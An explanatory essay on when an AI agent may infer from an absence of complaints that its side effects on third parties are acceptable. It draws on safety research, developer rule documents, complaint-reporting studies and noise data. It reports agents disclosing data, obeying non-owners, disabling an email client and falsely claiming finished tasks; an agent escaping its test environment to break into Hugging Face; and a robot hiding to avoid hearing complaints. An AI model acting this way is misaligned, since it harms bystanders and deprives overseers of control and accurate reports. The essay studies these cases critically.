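# Whose objections should count when an AI agent judges its own side effects

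## Side effects, third parties and the inference from silence

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Most current agents run on large language models. They send messages, edit files, place orders, change bookings and operate equipment, often for long stretches without a person checking each step. Along the way they cause *side effects*, which are changes that were not part of their goal. Many side effects are trivial, but others affect people who have never heard of the agent.

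No designer can tell an agent in advance which of its side effects people will accept, so the agent needs evidence. The easiest evidence to get is that nobody has complained. How good that evidence is depends on who could have complained and whose complaints would have mattered. Both issues are much older than AI. Courts have long had to decide when one landowner's noise wrongs the people next door, and which of them may sue. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what a person agrees to by staying silent.

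Suppose a shop owner puts an AI agent in charge of night deliveries and a diesel cooling unit in the yard. The owner wants full shelves by opening time, cold stock and low costs. The agent books lorries for the small hours, when the roads are empty, and runs the unit hard while the drivers unload. After 60 days it reviews the arrangement and has to decide whether to carry on. Its log shows no complaints, but the noise wakes one neighbour most nights. Another neighbour is abroad for a month, cannot be reached, and will come home to the same noise. A third breathes exhaust that has no smell. The unit also leaks fuel into soil that children not yet born will live beside.

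### Why an incomplete goal produces side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explained how an agent can cause harm without malfunctioning. Their example was a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which knocks over a vase because the straight path is quicker. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such mishap beforehand. An objective that covers one part of a large environment gives the rest no value, so an agent that optimises it will accept major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. In the same way, if a delivery to the shop costs a pound less at 2 a.m. than at 7 a.m. and the objective leaves out sleep, the agent will schedule it for 2 a.m.

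Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a change made without regard to them is more likely to make things worse than better. Although this is only a claim about averages, it gives an agent reason to presume that an unexamined change is unwelcome. A log with no objections should overturn that presumption only if the lack of objections is informative enough.

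A better objective would not remove the problem, because agents also work from incomplete models of the world. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) described a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but drives through puddles at full speed, soaking people on the pavement. The passengers got the quick, lawful journey they wanted, but the car's model did not include the fact that splashing people is undesirable. They also distinguished observing an effect from recognising that it is bad. For example, a robot's sensors may detect a scratch it has left on a wall while the robot has no information that anyone minds scratches.

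Language models have learned a lot about what people mind, but agents built on them still overlook damage they cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of coding agents harming users' files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These reports cannot show how often agents cause harm, because they leave out uneventful sessions. But they do show that an agent's impression that all is well is weak evidence, which makes other people's reactions more important.

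### Who "everybody" is

Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that an activity imposes on people who are not parties to it. "If everyone likes a side effect," they wrote, "there's no need to avoid it." This seems right as far as it goes. If the lamp over the shop's yard also lights a dark lane, and everyone who uses the lane is glad of it, the agent has no reason to switch it off.

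But the remark makes acceptability depend on who "everyone" is. The night schedule is acceptable if "everyone" means the owner and the staff, who all like it, but not if it includes the neighbour whom the noise wakes. The fuel leak could please or leave indifferent every person now living on the street and still be unacceptable once the children count. Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to understand all the other agents around it, including humans, and to avoid harming their interests. That is a wide group, but they did not say where it ends or whether it includes people who arrive later.

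Early technical methods avoided the issue by penalising change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward of *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Their baseline was the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at its last step, and their *d* was the average loss, over all possible states of the environment, in how easily the agent could still reach each one. The baseline mattered a good deal. When they used the starting state instead, the agent took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, since eating is irreversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalised any change in the agent's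 ability to pursue a set of other goals, and found in small grid worlds that even randomly generated goals produced cautious behaviour. Neither penalty includes a term for any person's interests. A penalty on lost reachability would be very small for a noise that wakes a neighbour every night, because the neighbour can always fall asleep again, but large for the removal of an old wall that the whole street wanted gone.

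Later researchers took other people into account. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) held that whether a change is good or bad depends on the people it affects. Their example is a robot that finishes its job still holding the only screwdriver, which suits the robot but nobody else. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) quoted the 2016 remark and built on it with a reward that counts other people's prospects as well as the agent's own task. Someone still has to choose which people count. In a follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) described a case where no choice pleases everyone. An agent's shortest route runs through Alice's flowers. If the designer gives Alice's welfare no weight, the agent tramples them. With a little weight, it walks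 around them. With a lot, it builds a fence, which protects the flowers but makes a third person, Bob, take the long way too.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) sets out the legal definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. For an AI agent, a *principal* is someone whose instructions it acts on, such as its user or the business that deploys it. A *third party* is anyone the agent affects who is not one of its principals. Agency law deals with incomplete instructions through implied authority. For example, an assistant told to send a document by overnight mail may reasonably choose the courier. The shop's agent can make a similar claim about its choice of delivery hour. That settles what the owner has permitted, but not whether the owner's permission justifies the effect on the neighbours. Riedl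 and Desai found that computer science had its own counterpart to implied authority, but that researchers had thought much less about third parties. Riedl and Desai were themselves concerned mostly with third parties who do business with an agent. The neighbours are a harder case because they have no dealings with it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist's idea to this arrangement, noting that an agent's order affects suppliers, competitors and sometimes workers, none of whom took part in the delegation that authorised it. Much current testing nevertheless judges side effects only from the user's standpoint. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on language-model agents has mostly addressed side effects in evaluation. One such evaluation, the 201-task benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), defines collateral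 damage as changes that fall outside what the user authorised. That definition covers an agent that guesses which email its user meant and sends the wrong one, but excludes noisy deliveries that the owner had approved. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise made the trade-off between finishing a task and avoiding its side effects depend on users' tolerance, although in their puddle example the user stays dry inside the car and the people splashed are outside it.

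A person outside the boundary can still be close to the task. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), researchers set up a shop's customer lookup to return the wrong customer first. While serving somebody else, agents then changed the account and leaked the data of that customer, who had the most reason to object but was not in the conversation.

### Objections and complaints

An *objection* is a reason a person has against an action, whether or not they voice it. A *complaint* is an objection voiced to someone who could respond. *Silence* is the absence of complaints, however many objections people have.

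An objection here is a reason against something, whether or not anyone feels annoyed. The neighbour who breathes the cooling unit's odourless exhaust is not annoyed but still has a reason against the unit. If "objection" meant felt annoyance, an agent's statement that nobody objected would be worth much less, because it would be true of any harm that people had not noticed.

People who object also need to know whom to tell. The woken neighbour who grumbles over breakfast has told someone, but the shop hasn't heard the complaint. With software agents, it is often hard to find the right person to complain to. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) pointed out that people can see the harm an agent does without being able to identify the account behind it. In their example, a badly configured price-monitoring agent swamps another company's servers, and the company has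 a record of the traffic but can't tell who is responsible. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but learned where it came from only when its investigation converged with a separate one at OpenAI. Human intruders are hard to trace too, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledged, and investigators can usually manage a single case, but tracing very many is difficult. The shop's neighbours can complain more easily than most people, since they can see the yard and knock on the door.

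Developers and researchers have described few formal routes for complaint. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed a way for someone to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a running agent. A single researcher did the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, so the count is weak evidence of how common such routes are in practice. It is consistent with Shi and DiFranzo's explanation that the person who gives an agent permission and the person who needs a remedy may be different people.

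The agent can affect how many complaints arrive. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no messes, and hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones. An agent whose score falls with each complaint has the same incentive to avoid hearing from people. If the shop's agent also answers the telephone, it could keep complaints out of its log by not picking up.

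### The argument from silence

"Nobody complained" can seem to answer three separate questions at once. Who has *standing*, meaning a right to have their objection considered? What does silence show about whether people object? How much does each objection weigh against the benefits of the action and other people's objections?

The answers can vary independently. A rival grocer who loses trade to the shop's fuller shelves has a reason to object to the night deliveries and may say so loudly, so there is no silence to interpret. The losses may be large, yet one can doubt that the agent has to take lost trade into account. Hardly anyone would doubt that the woken neighbour's objection counts, but it is unclear why the neighbour hasn't complained. The children's silence is not evidence of anything, and the dispute about them is whether people who do not yet exist can have a claim on the agent,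 and how strong a one. Even when an objection counts, the agent could know about it, take it seriously, and still find that something else outweighs it, as the need for fresh food in the morning might outweigh the neighbour's objection.

Written out in full, the inference from the quiet log runs as follows.

1. In 60 days the log recorded no complaint about the deliveries or the cooling unit.
2. If anyone had complained, the log would have recorded it.
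3. Everyone whose objection the agent must consider could have complained: they exist, they knew of the effect and its cause, and they could reach someone able to respond.
4. Anyone who could have complained, and had an objection, would have complained.
5. So nobody whose objection the agent must consider has one (from 1 to 4).
6. If nobody whose objection the agent must consider has one, the side effect is acceptable.
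7. So the side effect is acceptable (from 5 and 6).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The woken neighbour is a counterexample to premise 4, because this neighbour knows about the noise, objects to it and could knock on the shop's door, but has kept quiet. The other neighbours and the children cast doubt on premise 3. The traveller has heard nothing while away, the neighbour breathing the exhaust does not know about it, and the children cannot yet complain about anything.

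Shortening the list of people the agent must consider to those who were able to complain makes premise 3 true by definition, but it makes premise 6 much harder to believe. Premise 6 would then mean that a side effect is acceptable whenever nobody on the short list has a reason against it, whatever it does to everyone else. The word "everyone" in the 2016 remark raises the same difficulty. Even with a full list, the log could not show that a side effect met the remark's standard, because the remark requires that people *like* the side effect, and a person can have no objection to a lorry without liking it.

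Someone might instead defend the conclusion by treating silence as a way of agreeing, known as *tacit consent*, rather than as evidence of what people privately think. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and everyone understands that staying quiet means assent, a member who stays quiet has agreed, even if they have strong reasons against the proposal. An argument from tacit consent would not need premise 4, but it would require the neighbours to have understood that their silence would count as agreement, and nobody at the shop has told them so.

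If one of the premises is false, the deliveries may still be acceptable. Premise 6 states only one way for a side effect to be acceptable. It may also be acceptable because the objections are slight or the benefits outweigh them. An agent that finds a false premise has lost its reason for thinking the night schedule is acceptable, but it still has to find out whether it is.

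## Whom today's agents are told to consider

Premise 3 of the argument from the quiet log refers to everyone whose objection the agent must consider. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models behind many agents, have each published rules that bear on who that is. Both companies train their models on these rules but admit that the models don't always follow them, so the rules are better evidence of what the developers want than of what an agent will do.

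### Side effects that the user agrees to

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, then instructions from OpenAI, then those from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Text the model encounters while working, such as a web page, has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added two rules for agents in September 2025. Both are fixed rules, so developers and users cannot switch them off.

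The first requires a "scope of autonomy" that the agent and the user both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI compares it to the scope of work that a consulting firm submits to a client. A user planning a business trip to London, for example, might approve flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000. The agent must keep to the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. It must also stop after a set time unless someone confirms a new scope.

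Third parties have no say in the scope. OpenAI's examples of acceptable side effects are time or money spent and data or access required. Its suggested record of a scope has fields for tools, a deadline, a maximum cost and further details in free text. The shop's owner could write "no lorries before seven" in the free text, but none of the other fields would prompt the owner to think of the neighbours.

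The second rule, "Control and communicate side effects", applies within the scope. The agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. It should also avoid "bad surprises", by which OpenAI means lasting and unexpected bad outcomes from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. Lorries at 2 a.m. are not a bad surprise in this sense once the owner has approved them, even though a neighbour returning from a month abroad will be unpleasantly surprised by them.

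Under the same rule, the agent should prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, which gives the neighbours some protection. If the owner has left the delivery hour open, the agent has a reason to choose 7 a.m. If the owner has insisted on 2 a.m., the agent can still ask the drivers to turn off their engines. But the agent can try to limit disruption without finding out what the neighbours object to, and OpenAI does not state how much of the owner's money the agent should spend to protect a neighbour's sleep. When the right trade-off between side effects, cost and speed is unclear, the agent should ask the user to settle it as part of the scope.

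Third parties also matter when the agent interprets an instruction. It should work out what the instruction means by considering what developers, users, third parties and OpenAI plausibly want. If the owner writes "get everything in overnight", the agent might reasonably assume that the owner would rather not wake the neighbours. Here the neighbours' wishes are evidence of what the owner meant, so they matter less once the owner has been explicit.

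The owner cannot authorise some harms. OpenAI describes its fixed rules as mostly prohibitions, including on conduct that could cause direct physical harm to people or break the law. The fuel leak may well break a pollution law, in which case the owner's approval would not authorise it. OpenAI's announcements of revisions to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention side effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described agents as filling in details by themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

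### Weighing harm to people outside the conversation

Anthropic gives third parties a larger place. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have, distinguishes Claude's principals from other people whose interests Claude should give weight to. When their interests conflict, Claude should do whatever is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect everyone else.

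Claude is meant to avoid harming "non-human beings", among others, and to weigh the welfare of all sentient beings. If the shop's fuel reached a pond, the harm to the frogs would count even if no person minded.

How much a harm counts depends on how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Claude's role matters too, including whether it caused the harm directly and whether the harm would have happened anyway. The neighbour's loss of sleep is nearly certain, but it affects one household and ends when the deliveries do. The fuel leak may be very hard to reverse, and it will affect children, who are more vulnerable than most adults.

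Askell and colleagues illustrate consent with a user who wants information that could harm only that user. This is an easy case because the person who agrees is also the person at risk. But when the owner agrees to night deliveries, someone else loses sleep.

The constitution has no formula for combining these factors. It says Claude should avoid being morally responsible for actions whose risks, to people inside or outside the conversation, clearly outweigh the benefits. It might therefore allow a harm that only slightly outweighs the benefits. Askell and colleagues also warn that refusing to help is never automatically safe. If the agent cancelled the deliveries out of caution, the owner would open with empty shelves.

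Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what someone has asked it to do. It compares this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. Side effects often come from choices the agent was not told to make. If a shop owner asks for full shelves and the agent decides to restock at 2 a.m., the agent needs a better justification for that hour than if the owner had chosen it.

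This distinction is plausible as an account of blame, because an owner who names the delivery hour takes on some of the responsibility. But the neighbour loses the same amount of sleep either way. The distinction also leaves a loophole, because an agent could include the hour in a long list of details and get the owner to approve the whole list. The agent's choice would then arguably count as instructed, even though nobody had considered the neighbours.

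Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending it the same message, because its response works more like a policy than a single choice. They use the exercise mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, so it varies who is asking. It would also be worth imagining many people affected. If a thousand shops used the same agent and it woke one neighbour of each shop, it would wake a thousand people, but each shop's log could contain complaints from at most one of them.

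### Where an objection could go

An agent can have good instructions about third parties and still never hear from them. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticised Anthropic for promising that Claude will mean well without giving people a way to object when things go wrong. Nossel is a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, but was not writing on the Board's behalf. Nossel argued that the constitution offers no appeals, remedies or independent review. Nossel wanted people to get notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to contest harmful outputs.

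Most of the criticism is about Claude's users, who may want to know why it refused a request. But Nossel extended the demand for recourse to everyone the model might affect. The case for recourse is stronger for people who don't use Claude, because the woken neighbour, unlike a dissatisfied user, can't argue with the agent or stop using it. One could reasonably answer that an appeals procedure belongs outside the constitution, since Anthropic wrote that document mainly for Claude to read. But unless somebody sets up such a procedure, Claude has to guess at many of the interests it is supposed to weigh.

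OpenAI's rules make it hard for an agent to fill the gap by itself. If a user has trouble with a peer, the agent may suggest what the user might do, but it may never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, the shop's agent could suggest asking the neighbours about the noise, but could not write to them unless the owner's instructions covered it. It also may not act as an enforcer of morality and take the neighbours' side against the owner. If a neighbour emails the shop to demand an end to the deliveries, the email is evidence of an objection but has no authority as an instruction.

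*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows a good reason for that last limit. Six agents had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents sometimes followed instructions from people other than their owners, and sometimes disclosed sensitive information. In a dispute about confidentiality, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

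These cases don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were trying to break the agents and needed only one success to demonstrate a weakness. Shapira and colleagues also described attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. But the successes show why considering a person's interests has to be separate from obeying that person. The shop's agent should take the neighbour's sleep into account without letting anyone who claims to be a neighbour cancel the deliveries, since the rival grocer could make the same claim. In several cases the agents also reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If the shop's agent keeps its own complaints log, such false reports are a reason to doubt premise 2, that the log would have recorded any complaint.

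### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs a public experiment called AI Village. In April 2025 it gave four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could, and it has changed the goal many times since. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened when the agents began writing to strangers.

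The organisers reported in November that the Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses.

On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28, and at 10:43 Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, whose address it had found in the public records of Go's code. It then checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages and declared the act complete. This confirmed that the email had been sent, but not that Pike would welcome it. An agent running on GPT-5.2 thanked an educational charity and added that no reply was necessary, so it could expect silence whether the reader was pleased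 or annoyed.

Pike was furious and posted about it on the social network Bluesky. He was angry largely at the AI industry, for its spending and for what he saw as its damage to the planet and society, and he resented being thanked by its machines. Willison objected more narrowly that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it, and that no human had reviewed the emails before they went out. Some commenters blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the agent had signed with the name of Anthropic's model.

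Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not really dealt with the issue. They had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and Binksmith thought they probably should have done so sooner. He expected the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but said the reaction was "more negative than we would have predicted".

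Willison's account mentions no complaints from the people who received the earlier emails. If there were none, the organisers had learned very little from that. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so fewer than 150 of the 300 emails can have gone to addresses they had found, and a lack of complaints about emails that reached nobody is no evidence of how a real recipient would feel. Charities and journalists get plenty of unwanted email, and deleting a message is quicker than complaining about it, so real recipients were likely to stay silent whether or not they minded.

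Pike's objection was easier to notice because he is well known. He complained publicly, and Binksmith was responding to Willison's article when he replied. A less famous recipient could have been just as angry without anyone at Sage finding out. Willison quotes no reaction from Hejlsberg or van Rossum, but they may have minded too. Still, Pike's complaint does not show that most recipients were angry, since people who post about an email are not a random sample of those who got one.

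OpenAI's rules might not have prevented the emails. They list sending email as a side effect to control, but the users here were the organisers, who had given the agents email accounts to see what they would do in the real world. If a bad surprise depends on what the user meant to allow, the emails were not clearly one until the organisers decided that they did not want such emails. Anthropic's constitution, published the following month, has a stricter standard for uninstructed acts. That standard fits the case better, because nobody had told the agent to write to Pike.

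### People the agent does not know about

Pike could object because the email arrived in his inbox. If an agent changes someone's account by mistake, that person may not find out for some time, and the agent may not know that the person exists.

The wrong-customer test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* used 87 tasks from a benchmark in which agents serve a simulated shop's customers. The researchers added a second customer to each task, with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. Thirteen agents attempted every task, for a total of 1,131 conversations in each version of the test. When the shop's lookup tool returned the second customer first, the agents changed that customer's account in 23% of conversations, or 26% when the simulated user could also give a street address. They usually did so without questioning whether it was the right account. They also leaked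 the second customer's data in more than 90% of conversations. When the tool returned the right customer first, they did neither.

Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. Separate tests showed that the newest models could be more careful. When the tool reported a second matching record, they always opened it and then never went ahead with the action. They went ahead in at least 93% of runs when the tool returned only the first match and did not indicate that there was another.

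The researchers then changed the lookup tool. These are the results for the 13 agents with a user who knew the street address, averaged over the order of the two customers where it could matter:

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
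| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the user gave a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Partly hiding the street led agents to read out the other customer's street name in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen, as they tried to find out which account was the right one. The table does not include this drawback.

The researchers drew on the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that listeners accept what a speaker takes for granted "provided that nobody objects". A customer who asks for a change to "my account" assumes that the agent has found the right one. The second customer isn't there to object, so the researchers count a tool's result as the objection. By their standard, an agent may act if it has seen that each assumption behind the act is true, if the user has answered a question about it, or if the agent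 tells the user while the act can still be undone.

The last two conditions depend on the user, who may know nothing about the other customer. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. In none of those cases had the user given an answer that could distinguish the two customers, though in ten the user had given an answer that could not. Similarly, if an agent asks a shop's owner whether the neighbours mind the noise, the owner may not know, having never met them.

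Requiring a matching street protected the second customer without anyone consulting them. The shop could similarly use a booking system that refuses deliveries before 7 a.m., which would protect even the neighbour who is abroad. But such a safeguard works only against harms its designer foresaw, and a limit on delivery hours would do nothing about the fuel in the soil.

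## What the absence of complaints shows

The woken neighbour is a counterexample to premise 4 of the argument from the quiet log, that anyone who had an objection and could have complained would have done so. But the agent can still treat 60 days without a complaint as some evidence that the deliveries are harmless, and ask how far to lower its estimate of the chance that they are harming someone.

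### From harm to complaint

Before a complaint reaches the shop, a harmed neighbour has to notice the harm, trace it to the shop, know where to complain and take the trouble to do it. In 1980 the law and society scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described a similar sequence as "naming, blaming, claiming". People name an experience when they recognise it as an injury, blame someone when they hold that person responsible, and claim when they ask that person to put it right. They can drop out at any stage. The neighbour breathing the exhaust has not recognised an injury. A neighbour who thinks the lorries belong to the bakery next door has blamed the wrong business. The woken neighbour knows whose lorries they are but has not made a claim.

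The chance that a harmed person complains is the product of the chances of the four steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose these chances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. None of them is very low, but their product is 0.05, so 19 harmed people in 20 would not complain.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of that silence. Let *p* be the chance of harm before the agent looks at its log, and let *q* be the chance that at least one complaint arrives if the harm exists. If nobody complains about a harm that does not exist, then

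P(harm given silence) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose the agent initially puts the chance of harm at 20%. The inputs below are illustrative. The last two rows assume that any harm affects all fifty neighbours.

| Who could complain | Chance of silence if the harm exists | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, who would complain with probability 0.9 | 10% | 2% |
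| One neighbour, who would complain with probability 0.05 | 95% | 19% |
| Fifty neighbours, each with probability 0.05, independently | 8% | 2% |
| Fifty neighbours, with an even chance that none of them can notice the harm; otherwise each complains with probability 0.1 | 50% | 11% |

Silence from one neighbour who rarely complains lowers the agent's estimate only from 20% to 19%. Silence from fifty such neighbours lowers it to 2% if they act independently. In the last row, each neighbour taken alone still has a 0.05 chance of complaining, but the estimate falls only to 11%. Adding more neighbours cannot bring it below one in nine, because if none of them can smell the exhaust, a thousand will be as quiet as fifty.

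So before an agent counts the people who have not complained, it should check whether they might all be silent for the same reason. If the lorries are unmarked, nobody can easily trace the noise to the shop. If nobody answers the shop's phone, no caller can complain. Each neighbour may also assume that somebody else will ring. If that lowers the chance of taking the trouble to ring from 0.5 to 0.05, the silence of all fifty brings the estimate down only to 16%.

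### Who reports a damaged tree

To use the formula, the agent needs to know roughly how readily people complain, and it can't learn that from an empty log. City governments have the same problem. New York's 311 service receives over three million reports of non-emergency problems a year. When few reports about trees come from a district, the trees may be in good condition, or residents may not be reporting problems.

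*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there, and later reports, up to the time an inspector arrives, show how often people report it. Dividing the number of later reports by the total time over which they could have arrived gives a reporting rate, λ, and the average delay before a first report is 1/λ. The paper also proves that nobody could recover this rate from the reports without the duplicates.

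They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York's parks department between June 2017 and June 2020. People were quick to report obvious dangers. The estimated average delay in reporting a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer or pavement problems, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The department's inspectors suggested that residents have trouble finding root problems because the roots are often underground.

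These delays suggest how strongly 60 days without complaints count as evidence against different harms. If reports arrive at a steady rate of λ per day, the chance of silence over *t* days is *e* to the power −λ*t*. For the hazardous tree in Queens, 60 days of silence would be close to impossible, so an agent could be confident that no such tree was there. For the root problem in Queens, the chance of silence would be about 76%, so an agent that had put the chance of such a problem at 20% should lower it only to 16%. Even 16% may be too low, because the researchers' model also included an estimated 66% chance that an incident would draw no further reports while they were counting. Similarly, 60 quiet days would be strong evidence that the shop's lorries were causing no problem, but weak evidence that its fuel wasn't leaking.

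The delays also depended on who lived nearby. Reporting rates were higher in areas with more people per square mile, more graduates, higher incomes and a larger white share of the population. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported incidents about three times as fast as residents of Queens, even after Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between the incidents. The city typically fixed the most dangerous problems within 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens. Slow inspections and repairs account for part of that gap, but on average the city had fixed a problem in Manhattan before residents of any other borough had reported theirs. Results in Chicago were broadly similar, although some demographic patterns differed. Liu and colleagues did not establish why any group reports less, but they mention access and trust in government as possible influences.

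An agent that schedules deliveries for a chain of shops could make such gaps worse even without any information about race or income. If it moves noisy work away from addresses that complain, it will tend to move it towards people who complain less readily, and then record the lack of complaints as success. An agent could copy a remedy that New York's parks department was considering, which was to send inspectors to areas with low reporting rates without waiting for a report. For the shops, this could mean sending someone with a sound meter to streets with few complaints at 2 a.m.

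Duplicates can't help with every harm. The method assumes people report independently, which suits potholes better than bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected talk to each other. It also needs at least one report, and the shop has none. The owner could use rates from other shops, or look at reports from nearby. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) does the latter with reports of flooded streets in New York. Floods tend to affect adjacent areas together, so an area with no reports has probably flooded too if the areas around it have reports. Using reports from just after a storm, the model was better than simpler methods at predicting which reports would come in days later.

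### The callers and everyone else

Where people do complain, the number of complaints can be a poor measure of how many people object. In *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, Dourado and Russell (2016) collected records from large American airports. Of the 8,760 complaints that Reagan National Airport received in 2015, 6,852 came from one house in Washington, or almost 19 a day. Denver's airport received 4,870 complaints from 42 households, and one person who lived 30 miles away made 73% of the complaints. San Francisco's airport received 890,376 complaints from 9,561 callers.

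Dourado and Russell, writing for a market-oriented research centre, worried that a handful of callers were pushing regulators towards noise standards that waste fuel and raise fares. Their figures show that an agent should count complainants rather than complaints, but not that the households that never called were content. Someone who calls 19 times a day may be unusually sensitive to noise, or may just be unusually willing to call.

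House prices provide evidence about people who never complain. *The Economic Costs of Noise Pollution from Aircraft and Traffic* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study of over 85,000 home sales near airports in Boston, Chicago and Seattle from 2011 to 2016. New satellite-guided routes and runway changes had altered the noise in ways that residents could not have foreseen. Each extra decibel lowered prices by 0.6% to 1%. In Seattle, the researchers estimated that people would pay an average of $221 a year to reduce the noise by one decibel. Dourado and Russell's records show only 1,006 complaints to Seattle's airport in 2014, nearly two thirds of them from three people, so the noise clearly affected many people who did not complain.

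Prices are also biased, because what people will pay depends on what they can afford. The same study found that willingness to pay was higher in richer areas. A poor household that would pay $50 a year for quiet may mind the noise as much as a rich one that would pay $500. An agent that used prices instead of complaints would therefore still undercount some of the people complaints undercount.

Complaints do contain some information about noise. *Perception vs. Reality* (2021) cites earlier research by Gillen and Levesque in which further complaints became more likely as noise near airports increased, though social and economic factors mattered too. Sudden changes may also be easier to complain about than gradual ones. On 18 September 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration changed the flight paths into and out of Phoenix overnight and without warning. *Valuing Noise Pollution* (Kuminoff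 and Mandia, 2025) uses this change to estimate what quiet is worth to home buyers. In 2015, according to Dourado and Russell, 1,338 households complained to the Phoenix airport and 42 to Denver's. Their table has no figures for Phoenix before the change, so attributing the complaints to the new flight paths is a guess, but residents there knew when the noise had started and whom to blame. The shop's night deliveries also began on a particular date, whereas no neighbour could say when the leak began.

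### Grievances that people do not feel

A whole town may stay quiet about a harm that everyone can see. In a 1971 study, the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Several companies ran the mills in East Chicago, whereas Gary depended on U.S. Steel, which had founded the city in 1906. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power helped keep pollution off Gary's political agenda, even when the company did nothing, because people did not press an issue they expected to lose.

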